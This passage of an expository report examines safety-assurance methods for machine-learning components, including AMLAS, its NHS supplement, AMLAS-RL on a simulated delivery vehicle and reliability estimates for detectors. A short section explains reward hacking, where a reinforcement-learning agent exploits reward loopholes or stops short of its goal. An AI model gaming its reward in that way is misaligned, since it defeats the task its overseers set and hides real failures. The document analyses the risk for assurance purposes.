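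The University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) presents Articulate Pro as evidence for a wider rollout. The study supports the claim that three specialist hospitals used the AI suite without a visible change in their overall pattern of diagnoses, but it did not follow patients long enough to measure harm.

### The NHS supplement to AMLAS

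NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* adapts AMLAS for healthcare. It followed *Review of the AMLAS Methodology for Application in Healthcare* (2022), which appraised the method with health technology manufacturers. According to the University of York, the project partners found that AMLAS closely matched existing practice but needed more detail on healthcare.

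The supplement is for manufacturers and covers five topics:

- **The whole system.** Teams should analyse the clinical pathway as well as the software. SHARD is among the suggested methods.
- **Clinicians.** They should help to define the operating domain, write the ML safety requirements, check the data and test the installed system.
- **Measures of performance.** A high average score can hide poor results on rare conditions. Teams should also consider qualities that are hard to measure, such as trust.
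- **Data.** The model needs a safety requirement for data drift, meaning that patients or images in use come to differ from those in training. Teams should also look for bias against groups of patients.
- **Deployment.** The manufacturer and the hospital should agree who integrates the system, who monitors it and who manages changes.

The last topic most directly addresses how evidence is divided in the prostate case, but it doesn't require a manufacturer to show a hospital its test results or hazard records.

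The guidance is based on two standards that are required by law, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health IT and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* states that both developers and adopters must carry out a risk assessment. An AMLAS safety case could form part of the manufacturer's evidence under DCB0129, while the prostate deployment case is closer to what DCB0160 requires of a hospital. AMLAS is only one way to produce some of the evidence needed to comply.

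NHS Digital last edited the supplement in February 2023, and it was still online in July 2026. It refers to the 2021 version of AMLAS, so some of its directions no longer match the method. For example, teams following it would deal with changes to a model under claim G6.8, but the 2025 argument pattern for stage 6 ends at G6.6. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* lists AI and machine learning among the reasons for reviewing the two legal standards. No published outcome of that review has been found.

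### New versions and other hospitals

Paige fixes the model in each release, and hospitals cannot adjust it. This makes the results easier to interpret, since all three hospitals used the same software, but they apply only to that version. Jia and colleagues note that an updated algorithm needs a new regulatory review and that clinicians must learn how its mistakes have changed. An updated model could find more cancers but draw worse maps, and Jia and colleagues don't specify how many cases a hospital should recheck or which results should make it return to the old version.

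Moving the suite to another hospital raises similar questions, even if the software stays the same. The three hospitals connected it to their systems in different ways, and the safety case describes a simplified version of one of these setups. According to the safety case, some connections are likely to be more hazardous than others, and the importance of each hazard is likely to vary with local practice. Differences in staining and scanning can also affect models of this kind.

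The users will differ too. All the pathologists in Articulate Pro were certified specialists in urological pathology, while non-specialists read most prostate biopsies in the UK. Browning and colleagues expect non-specialists to benefit more from the AI, and earlier studies support this. But non-specialists may be less able to recognise when the AI is wrong, and the safety case relies on the pathologist to control almost every error in its output. A hospital without specialists would need its own evidence that its pathologists can control these errors.

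## An extension tested in simulation: a vehicle trained by reinforcement learning

AMLAS requires a team to collect and check its data before training starts. This works for supervised learning because the data do not depend on the model. In reinforcement learning, the model (usually called an agent) produces its own data, because each action affects what data it gets next. An agent that turns left early in training may learn little about what lies to the right. The team therefore has no finished collection of examples to divide into three data sets.

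It has no labels either. A person can label a picture as showing a pedestrian, but can't label a pair of wheel speeds as safe without knowing what happens next. This problem was smaller for the AI Clinician, which learned from existing hospital records.

Paterson and colleagues list reinforcement learning among the areas where AMLAS needs more work. Imrie and colleagues adapt AMLAS for reinforcement learning, call the adaptation AMLAS-RL, and illustrate it with a simulated delivery vehicle.

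### Three limits for a delivery vehicle

The agent sets the speeds of the vehicle's left and right wheels. It must reach a goal while avoiding one obstacle and eight unsafe zones, which stand for any hazard that could gradually damage the goods, such as radiation. The positions are random. Three rings of 16 sensors measure the distances to the goal, the zones and the obstacle. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per timestep whatever it does, so a mission lasts at most 250 timesteps.

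Stage 1 is the same as in AMLAS. After a hazard analysis, the team set three requirements:

- The vehicle reaches the goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions.
- It spends no more than 20 timesteps of a mission in unsafe zones.
- It hits the obstacle in at most 10% of missions.

The second limit comes from the hazard analysis, because about 20 timesteps in the zones would put the goods at substantial risk. The 60% target comes from unspecified "domain knowledge", and the 10% limit has no stated basis. Collisions endanger the operators, who have to retrieve the damaged vehicle. The 10% limit would allow a collision on one delivery in ten, although the training plan describes collisions as catastrophic.

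In stage 2, the team adopted all three requirements unchanged, because this agent controls the whole vehicle. If it had only steered, the team would have had to translate them into requirements on steering. Imrie and colleagues also add a task to this stage, in which engineers identify the requirements that may conflict with reaching the goal, because the reward will have to balance them. In this study, those are the limits on collisions and on time in the zones. The robustness requirement that AMLAS calls for is missing, as it was in the sepsis study.

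### Plans in place of data sets

AMLAS-RL changes Stage 3 the most. It keeps the four properties of good data but applies them to whatever generates the agent's experience, usually a simulator. To be accurate, the simulator must reproduce the real system's dynamics; to be complete, it must cover the operating environment; and to be relevant, its sensor readings must match those of the deployed system. Balance depends on a training plan that makes the agent explore widely and return to some states.

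Three plans then replace the three data sets.

| Plan | What it replaces | Contents for the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Training plan | Development data | An initial 500 episodes with random positions, each ending at the goal, at a collision or after 500 timesteps |
| Internal test plan | Internal test data | 1,000 random missions, each ending at the goal, at a collision or when the energy runs out |
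| Verification plan | Verification data | 500 random missions, 250 that start 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle, and 5,000 to build a formal model |

A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers. This secrecy offers less protection than hidden images do, because the random missions follow the same rules as the training episodes. Only the 250 starts near the obstacle are designed to test a difficult situation. The teams' independence is also hard to judge, because Imrie and colleagues do not identify the members of either team and all five authors work in the same department.

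The study gives no specific data requirements for the vehicle and no report justifying them. It moves directly to the plans, so the four properties remain general advice.

### Training the agent

In stage 4, the developers used Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient, a method suited to continuous actions such as wheel speeds. It trains two neural networks, an actor and a critic. The actor receives the 48 sensor readings and outputs two wheel speeds. The critic estimates how much reward an action will eventually bring, and the actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly.

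The reward at each timestep is

reward = β × (previous distance to goal − present distance) − penalty,

where β is a scaling factor. The penalty is 0.1 for a timestep in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. The published formula gives the penalties the wrong sign, so that a collision would earn 10 points. This is probably a misprint, since an agent trained that way should have sought out the obstacle.

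AMLAS-RL requires the development log to record the reward function. The log should also explain the choice of reward values, because they reflect a judgement about safety. In this example, one collision carries the same penalty as 100 timesteps in unsafe zones, which is five times the limit for a whole mission. Imrie and colleagues do not justify that ratio.

### What the tests found

The last row of the table is calculated by subtraction, because a mission that ended neither at the goal nor in a collision must have run out of energy.

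| | Limit | Internal tests | Random verification | Starts near the obstacle | Formal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average timesteps in unsafe zones | 20 in any mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |
| Ran out of energy | None | 32.2% | 33.8% | 34.8% | 33.8% |

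Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle generally met its requirements but missed those on reaching the goal and on unsafe zones when it started near the obstacle. They therefore treat verification as failed and advise a return to stage 3. The missing robustness requirement makes this verdict harder to interpret. If 60% is an average over all missions, a lower rate from difficult starts doesn't violate the requirement. If it applies to every kind of start, the team should have stated that in stage 2.

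The general results are also only weak evidence that the vehicle meets the success target. The success rate of 60.8% in 500 missions has a 95% margin of about four percentage points either way, and a vehicle with a true rate of 59%, below the target, would still reach it in about a third of such tests. The 57.6% from 250 difficult starts could likewise have fallen short of the target by chance. The evidence on collisions is stronger, because the 5.4% rate is well below the limit.

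The unsafe-zone requirement limits each mission to 20 timesteps in the zones, so comparing that limit with the average across missions, as the team did, is the wrong test. If a quarter of missions spent 62 timesteps in the zones and the rest spent none, the average would be 15.5, but a quarter of missions would violate the requirement. The team recorded the time for each mission, so it could have reported how many exceeded the limit.

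About a third of missions ended with an empty battery, and some of those vehicles may have stopped inside an unsafe zone. The test stops counting when the battery runs out, but the goods would remain exposed until somebody retrieved them. If the hazard were radiation, that person would be exposed too. The study considers the risk of retrieving a damaged vehicle, but not of retrieving an undamaged one from an unsafe zone.

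One figure must also be wrong or come from a different number of runs, because a collision rate of 7.56% over 1,000 missions would mean 75.6 collisions.

### What the formal model adds

The verification team also built a Markov model, which represents a mission as a series of steps between simplified states. Each state records whether the vehicle is travelling safely, in an unsafe zone, at the goal or in a collision, along with its remaining energy and its distances from the obstacle and the zones. The team estimated the probability of each step from 5,000 simulated missions, then calculated the results in the last column with PRISM, a program for checking such models.

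The mathematical check with PRISM adds little to the tests, because its probabilities come from simulated missions. If vehicles in a certain state moved to the goal in 30 of 100 cases, the model gives that step a probability of 30%. When PRISM follows all the steps from the same starting states, the share of missions that reach the goal must equal the share in the 5,000 simulated missions. The same is true of collisions and the average time in unsafe zones. Unless the team adjusted the probabilities, the last column is effectively another simulation test with more runs.

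A model like this could be more useful for questions about particular situations, such as the chance of a collision once the vehicle is close to the obstacle with little energy left. The accuracy of the answer would depend on whether the simplified states retain enough information. They omit the direction the vehicle faces and its distance from the goal, both of which affect where it goes next. Imrie and colleagues advise teams to assess whether such a simplification is adequate, but do not report doing so themselves.

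The published formulas also swap two labels. As written, they require the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions and reach the goal in at most 10%. The results suggest that the team checked the intended properties, but an assessor would need to see the file that PRISM ran.

### Are the tests independent of the reward?

Reward hacking occurs when an agent exploits a loophole in the reward instead of doing the intended task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends recording measures of actual task performance separately from the training reward. AMLAS-RL likewise treats the reward as a sign of whether the agent is learning, and requires separate measures to show whether the agent is safe.

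For reaching the goal, the separation works. The published reward has no bonus for arrival. If we ignore the discount on later rewards, the distance terms add up to

β × (distance at the start − distance at the end).

Driving back and forth earns no reward, which closes one common loophole. But a vehicle that stops just short of the goal gets almost the full reward, with no penalty for taking longer or running out of energy. The agent also has no energy reading, so it can't hurry when its battery is low. Successful missions took only 89 timesteps on average, so many of the vehicles that ran out of energy had probably stopped making progress. The reward could largely hide this problem, which is visible in the share of completed missions.

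The measures of collisions and unsafe zones are less independent, because the training penalties and the formal model use the same distances, 0.1 for the obstacle and 0.2 for a zone. If a real zone extended further than 0.2, the agent would learn the wrong boundary and the tests would not detect the error.

None of the measures covers how the vehicle drives. Imrie and colleagues give the example of an agent that could pass every test in the table while always driving in reverse, which could endanger the goods depending on how the vehicle carries them. They propose looking for such behaviour in stage 6, but the verification team could have measured direction and sudden acceleration in stage 5.

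### The simulator and a real vehicle

Imrie and colleagues state that the simulator they used, Safety-Gymnasium, can capture the vehicle and its environment "perfectly". They offer no evidence for this, and in a sense they need none, because the vehicle exists only in the simulator. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents the software as a benchmark for comparing learning methods, which is a different purpose from providing evidence about a particular machine.

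For a real vehicle, that assumption would become one of the largest claims in the safety case, because the wheels would slip, the motors would respond late, and the vehicle would use more energy when it accelerated. The simulated sensors also report the distance to an unsafe zone directly. A real vehicle might need a map or a second learned component to recognise the zones, and the learned component would need its own safety argument.

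*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) offers a more detailed way to look for the resulting problems. Its framework, which is separate from AMLAS-RL, divides a mission into phases and tests the agent in each one under disturbances such as sensor noise, a partly blocked view, delayed readings and slow motors. The failures then guide changes to the training or restrictions on the conditions of use. A similar search could give the delivery vehicle its missing robustness requirement. But the paper tests the framework on a simulated drone, so it doesn't show that the disturbances match those of a real flight.

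Because the vehicle failed stage 5, Imrie and colleagues describe stage 6 without carrying it out. They would test the whole delivery, including the tasks before and after the drive. Their erroneous behaviour log would record sequences of states, since a single wheel command rarely explains a crash. If the log showed a dangerous pattern, they might add a shield, which replaces an unsafe action with a predefined safe one.

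*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes shielding as a way to keep an agent provably safe while it operates. Senczyszyn and colleagues caution that shields struggle with behaviour the designers did not anticipate. The delivery vehicle poses a more basic difficulty because no single action is always safe. Stopping prevents a collision, but stopping inside an unsafe zone prolongs the vehicle's exposure.

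### Other uses and criticism

A search to October 2026 found no application of AMLAS-RL by another team and no published criticism specific to it. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's AMLAS page did not mention the extension in August 2026.

Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the task with a physical robot, such as the Husky, after training in a simulator. They also want to examine an overlap between stages 3 and 4. Developers design the reward in stage 4, but the reward influences which states the agent explores and therefore what data it learns from. Changing the reward could mean that the data no longer meets the team's requirements. No published results from this follow-up work have been found.

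Four of the five authors have also worked on a robotic arm for cleaning up contaminated gloveboxes, the sealed enclosures in which nuclear workers handle radioactive material. The University of York describes the project as a study of how to use reinforcement learning safely in the arm, but this description does not show that the team applied AMLAS-RL.

Imrie and colleagues cite an earlier safety case, from 2024, by Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues for a reinforcement learning component in a physical research vehicle, the Quanser QCar. According to Imrie and colleagues, it built on AMLAS and SMIRK but applied only three AMLAS stages, after the component existed. Nobody who wrote it helped to write AMLAS, so SMIRK is not the only independent use of the method, although York's own lists suggest it is. SMIRK is still the only independent use known to cover all six stages.

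In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) propose their own framework instead of using AMLAS, because they consider safety cases for reinforcement learning components hard to construct. They demonstrate it on three applications in small uncrewed aircraft, a more varied set of examples than York's single vehicle.

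*Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components* (2025) argues that AMLAS does not deal sufficiently with changes in the operating environment, and proposes an extension called AMLAS-r. This criticism also applies here, since the delivery vehicle's results got worse when only its starting position changed, and the study did not test it with a moving obstacle or a different number of zones.

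The agent may also change. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, by Bragg and Habli, had already outlined a safety argument for adaptive systems. Imrie and colleagues summarise that argument as relying on continuous monitoring, safe reconfiguration and fail-safe transitions. AMLAS-RL gives more detailed instructions for development, but its verification results apply to one trained model. If the vehicle kept learning during deliveries, the team would need a rule for when to stop it and repeat the tests.

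## From test results to a claim of safety

For SMIRK, the wildfire alert and the delivery vehicle, test results that met numerical limits served as evidence that the model's contribution to risk was acceptable. That conclusion follows only if the limit is strict enough, the test data resemble the conditions of use, and the test score corresponds to a known rate of failure in those conditions.

Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that AMLAS leaves three questions open: how to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements, how to justify data criteria on safety grounds, and how to monitor a system so that its requirements and verification evidence stay valid throughout its life.

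### From tolerable harm to a target

A model's target should follow from how much harm people will tolerate from the whole system. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, set out a way to derive it. They begin with principles that regulators already use to decide what is tolerable:

- A British principle is to reduce the remaining risk as far as is reasonably practicable, given the cost and effort.
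- French law requires a new railway system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones.
- In the United States, the maker of a new medical device must show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.
- A fourth principle rules out any significant increase in risk for the group of people with the lowest natural death rate.

The wildfire team's comparison with FIRMS resembles the French rule. Dong and colleagues consider average human performance a promising benchmark for many learned systems. But choosing a benchmark doesn't settle how safe a system must be, since the targets they cite for self-driving cars range from as safe as a human driver to a hundred times safer.

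The analysts next do a hazard analysis with guidewords, similar to the SHARD analysis in the prostate study. They link each cause to its consequences through a chain of events, then combine the chains into a fault tree, a diagram of the component failures that lead to an accident. The probability of the accident is roughly the sum of the probabilities of two rare failures if either is enough to cause it, and their product if both must happen and they are independent.

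Suppose, with invented figures, that an underwater vehicle may hit a pipeline on no more than one approach in 100,000. It does so only if its camera model fails to recognise the pipe and its sonar also misses it. If the sonar fails on one approach in 100, the model may fail on one in 1,000, because

1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000.

But if something about a particular pipe causes both sensors to fail, the failures are not independent. In the worst case, the sonar fails whenever the camera model does, and the vehicle hits a pipeline on one approach in 1,000, which is a hundred times the tolerable rate.

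No calculation of this kind supports SMIRK's borrowed 93% target, and the road-sign example leaves out the figures. Dong and colleagues go furthest, but they don't give a number for their own vehicle either. They propose the performance of human divers and remote operators as the benchmark, note that data on it may be lacking, and urge manufacturers and operators to start collecting it.

### From test data to the operating domain

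A model's failure rate depends on what it meets. Suppose a detector misses 1% of signs in clear weather and 10% in fog. A test set that is half fog gives a miss rate of 5.5%. On roads where 2% of signs appear in fog, the rate is

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 10% = 1.18%.

A system's operational profile is the mix of inputs it will meet in use. AMLAS verification data deliberately differ from that mix because testers in stage 5 are meant to favour difficult cases. This helps them find faults, such as the wildfire network's failure in cities, but it also means that the overall test score is not an estimate of the failure rate in use.

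*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components*, an earlier version of the same work by Zhao, Huang and colleagues, criticizes ordinary accuracy tests more broadly. The accuracy calculation assumes that the test set represents the operational profile, which it rarely does. The test set also covers a tiny part of the possible inputs, and the score does not show how the model behaves on slight variations of the images tested.

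Meeting the four AMLAS criteria for data (relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance) does not give a team the missing proportions. Balance may even move the data further from them, since it calls for enough examples of rare classes. An operational profile would help with the second open question, because a team could use it to calculate the most a gap in the data could raise the failure rate. If a combination of conditions that the tests left out makes up 0.1% of use, the model's failure rate can rise by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if it fails there every time. The team could defend the gap by comparing that figure with its target. The wildfire team had 1,800 combinations to cover and could not do this without knowing how often each one occurs over Oregon.

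### From a score to a failure rate

The road-sign detector must find a stop sign in 95% of frames. If the car needs only one detection in five frames to stop, its failure rate depends on whether the misses are independent. If they are, the car fails to stop at a sign with probability 0.05⁵, or about three times in ten million. If the detector instead misses the same 5% of signs in every frame, the car fails to stop at one sign in 20. The detector scores 95% in both cases, but the failure rates differ by a factor of 160,000.

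Zhao and colleagues avoid the problem by counting only the image in which an object first becomes large enough to recognise. Each object then supplies one input, which they treat as independent of the others. They need separate claims, each with its own evidence, that the system gets the object's position right, recognises it in time and keeps track of it afterwards.

Counting this way would drastically reduce the size of the SMIRK verification dataset. Its 202,712 pedestrian images came from 1,848 simulated runs, 616 for each of three pedestrian figures. An average run produced about 110 images over 11 seconds. A person walking at one metre per second moves 10 cm between one image and the next, so a detector that recognises the person in one will almost certainly do so in the other. When Borg and colleagues divided the development data, they kept all images from a run together so that "almost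 identical" pictures would not end up in both the training and validation sets.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent images that would carry the same information:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of images, m is the number in each run, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same run. If ρ is 0.5, the 202,712 images are worth about 3,650 independent ones. If every image in a run gives the same result, they are worth 1,848.

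Even 1,848 is too large a sample size for some questions. The runs repeat the same 616 routes with three different figures, so the sample size is only three for testing whether SMIRK recognises people whose appearance is new to it. The component's miss rate was 3.2% overall but almost 9% for the road worker, and a fourth figure's rate could easily be just as far from the overall rate. Treating all the images within 50 metres as independent would hide this uncertainty, because it would give the 3.2% a margin of only about 0.1 percentage points either way.

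### Thirteen runs without a failure

In 13 of the system tests, SMIRK correctly ignored a geometric shape on a collision course with the car. If the true rate of false braking is p and the runs are independent and random, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce such a result at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

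| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 13 | 21% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Passing all 13 random runs would therefore be compatible with braking for one shape in five. To support a claim of one failure in 1,000, the team would need 2,995 runs without a failure, or about 4,740 runs with one failure.

The 21% only illustrates the scale of the problem, because the team did not choose its 13 runs at random. It used pairwise testing to select them from 324 combinations of shape, position, distance and speeds, as it did for the pedestrian scenarios. Pairwise testing is a sensible way to look for faults that arise when two conditions coincide. But the selection does not reflect how often each condition occurs, so the results cannot support a valid estimate of the failure rate, high or low.

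The published list of 13 runs also omits two cases from the team's plan, shapes that stand still and shapes that start in the middle of the road. The runs therefore did not test an object lying in the lane, which is an obvious cause of ghost braking.

Running 2,995 random tests in a simulator would be feasible, since at 11 seconds each they would take about nine hours of simulated time. Deciding what to sample from is harder. Sampling at random from the simulator's few shapes would give a precise failure rate for spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids, but no failure rate for the bins, animals and shadows on a real road.

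### A failure rate built from small regions

Dong and colleagues try to make better use of each test. The quantity they estimate is the probability that a model misclassifies the next random input. Their method divides all possible inputs into small regions, called cells, and adds up

λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ,

where Opᵢ is the share of inputs that will fall in cell i and λᵢ is the chance that the model misclassifies an input there. The first factor comes from the operational profile and the second from tests of robustness around known examples.

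They demonstrate it on a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, in which a model sorts points on a square into two classes. The calculation has four steps:

1. **Divide the square.** In the data, points of different classes are never closer than about 0.004013. Cells with sides of 0.004 should therefore contain only one class each. This gives 250 × 250 cells.
2. **Estimate the profile.** A statistical method places a smooth bump on each data point and adds up the bumps. The height of the total above a cell indicates how often inputs will fall there.
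3. **Test each cell.** The software draws random points in the cell and counts how many the model misclassifies. If the cell contains a labelled data point, that label is the correct answer. If it contains none, the model's own majority vote serves as the correct answer. A cell with conflicting labels counts as a complete failure.
4. **Combine the results.** The weighted sum gives the estimate, and the uncertainty in the two factors gives an upper bound.

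Weighting the cells by the profile instead of equally raises the misclassification rate from 0.30% to 0.49%, because the model makes most of its mistakes near the border between the classes, where inputs are also most common.

Dong and colleagues repeated the calculation on two artificial data sets.

| Data set | Error on ordinary test points | Estimated rate, λ | 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
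| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse artificial data | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense artificial data | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

The second column gives reason to doubt the third. If the test points follow the operational profile, their error rate is already an unbiased estimate of λ, yet the new method's estimate is almost four times lower for the Siemens challenge and nearly ten times lower for the sparse data. Dong and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the models are robust, but the labelling rule in step 3 could also explain it. In a cell without data, the rule uses the model's own vote as the correct label, so a model that is consistently wrong there is counted as right, and sparse data leave more such cells.

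The upper bounds may also be too low. They equal the estimate plus 1.96 times a figure that the published results list as the variance, but the formula requires its square root, the standard deviation. If the figure is a standard deviation mislabelled as a variance, the bounds don't change. If it is a variance, the bound for the Siemens challenge rises from 0.49% to 0.88%, which is still less than half the test error.

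### The underwater vehicle

Images need a different version of the method, because a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 values. If the space of possible pictures were divided into cells, the number of cells would have more than 100,000 digits. Dong and colleagues use a neural network to compress each collected picture into eight numbers, and estimate the operational profile from those. They then pick a limited number of pictures at random, test the model on small changes to the pixels of each, and take a weighted average of the results.

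The team tried this on a simulated BlueROV2, a small underwater vehicle that had to inspect equipment, keep a safe distance and return to its docking cage. A YOLO detector had to recognise the cage and five other objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and a floating ball. The team trained the detector on images from a large simulated pool and simulated the vehicle's missions in a virtual copy of the university's wave tank.

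The team's hazard analysis found that if the detector passes a wrong object to the route planner, the vehicle may navigate erratically, come too close to the equipment, hit it or fail to complete the inspection. The proposed safeguards included acoustic guidance, a minimum reliability for recognising critical objects, and keeping a larger distance whenever the detector is uncertain.

Dong and colleagues plot the vehicle's estimated misclassification rate against the number of pictures sampled. The weighted and unweighted estimates were similar because the operational profile was fairly flat. Adversarial training, in which a model learns from images altered to fool it, improved the result.

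A second study used a real wheeled robot that recognised five traffic signs. The same kind of training reduced its detector's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the reliability estimate indicated that this loss of accuracy could outweigh the gain in robustness. This result is useful for AMLAS stage 4 because a team that tested only robustness might have chosen the worse model.

The underwater study still falls well short of supporting a claim that the vehicle is safe. It sets no target derived from tolerable harm, so nobody can tell whether the estimated rate is low enough. The estimate also covers only the classification of objects, not their location, which the vehicle needs to keep its distance. Zhao and colleagues report a test precision of 0.92, averaged over the six objects, when a predicted box must have an overlap of at least 0.5 with the true one. When the required overlap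 is 0.75, the average drops to 0.57, and precision for the docking cage drops from 0.91 to 0.34. The detector usually recognised the cage but often outlined it poorly, which could matter a great deal when the vehicle tries to enter it.

### What the estimate assumes

Dong and colleagues list seven assumptions.

| Assumption | How it may fail |
|---|---|
| Inputs of different classes lie a minimum distance apart, and the data reveal that distance | New data may contain a closer pair |
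| The data represent the operational profile | Developers often collect balanced data instead |
| Every input in a small enough cell has the same correct label | The estimated distance may be too large |
| The model does better than random guessing in every cell | It may be consistently wrong about some kind of input |
| Inputs are spread evenly within a cell | Natural variation, such as changes in light, may follow a pattern |
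| The estimates for different cells, and the two factors in each, are independent | Dong and colleagues accept that this is hard to justify |
| For images, the choice of sample is the main source of uncertainty | Errors in the profile or the robustness tests may be larger |

The fourth assumption would matter most for a fault like SMIRK's rejection of the road worker. If the component always rejected him, its votes would make the wrong answer count as correct in cells without labelled data. The version for images would also miss the fault, because it tests only inputs close to the pictures the team has collected and would produce no evidence about a kind of person who appears in none of them. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have such regions of failure, and suggest paying people to label more data.

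Their method therefore still requires judgement. The estimate comes with its own safety argument, in which each assumption is a claim that the team must justify for its application. They doubt that any other method achieves the same rigour with weaker assumptions, and they may be right, but a reader who rejects any of the seven assumptions has no reason to trust the upper bound.

### When the conditions change

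An estimate can become wrong even if the model doesn't change. If the share of signs seen in fog rises from 2% to 20%, the detector in the earlier example will miss 2.8% of signs instead of 1.18%. Repeating the original tests would not reveal this increase.

Dong and colleagues suggest updating the operational profile from the data the system receives in service, with a separate check for sudden shifts. This needs no labelled data, so a vehicle could do much of it automatically. It would partly answer the third open question, on monitoring, by showing when the old weights no longer apply.

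Measuring the failures themselves is harder. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian has no record of the failure unless another sensor, the driver or an accident reveals it. Denney and Pai's method counts failures in service, so it also depends on noticing each one. Labelled examples from service would also let a team check whether inputs of different classes are closer together than it had assumed, and redraw the cells if they are.

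### The defence of an argument without a number

A failure rate depends on so many things that a team may reasonably decline to state one. A sound argument about the errors that affect safety would be more useful than a precise rate for other errors. Paterson and colleagues distinguish a claim about a component's safety from a claim about its reliability or performance. They also criticise Dong and colleagues, among others, for not explaining how to connect model development to the safety case.

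The main argument for a qualitative safety case is that it makes assumptions visible and open to challenge, even when nobody can estimate a failure rate. Goal Structuring Notation has separate symbols for assumptions, context and justifications, and each claim holds only within its stated context. For example, the diagram of the first AMLAS pattern includes the assumption that the safety process has identified the right requirements for the component, so an assessor who disagrees can see which part of the argument to challenge.

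The published cases give this defence some support. The wildfire team mistakenly applied a national limit on false alarms to a single state. Readers can see the mistake because the team recorded where the limit came from, instead of reporting only that the network met its target.

Paterson and colleagues suggest that a team may need an extra argument for trusting each description the safety case relies on, such as that of the operating domain, but they omit these arguments from the pattern to keep it clear. They also cite work by Burton and colleagues on how uncertainty affects confidence in a safety argument. Without some treatment of confidence, a claim backed by three figures from simulation appears in the same kind of box as one backed by thousands of independent trials.

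Making a safety argument visible also helps only if someone examines it and notices its flaws. SMIRK's article passed journal review even though it gave two different limits for the same requirement, and the component met only the looser one. This is a single case, but researchers could measure how often reviewers miss flaws by planting known errors in a safety case, such as a borrowed target or a test set that leaves out part of the domain, and counting how many of them independent assessors find. The SMIRK team already used a related technique, capture-recapture, when inspecting its documents. Assessors could apply the same calculation to a finished argument to estimate roughly how many flaws a review had missed.
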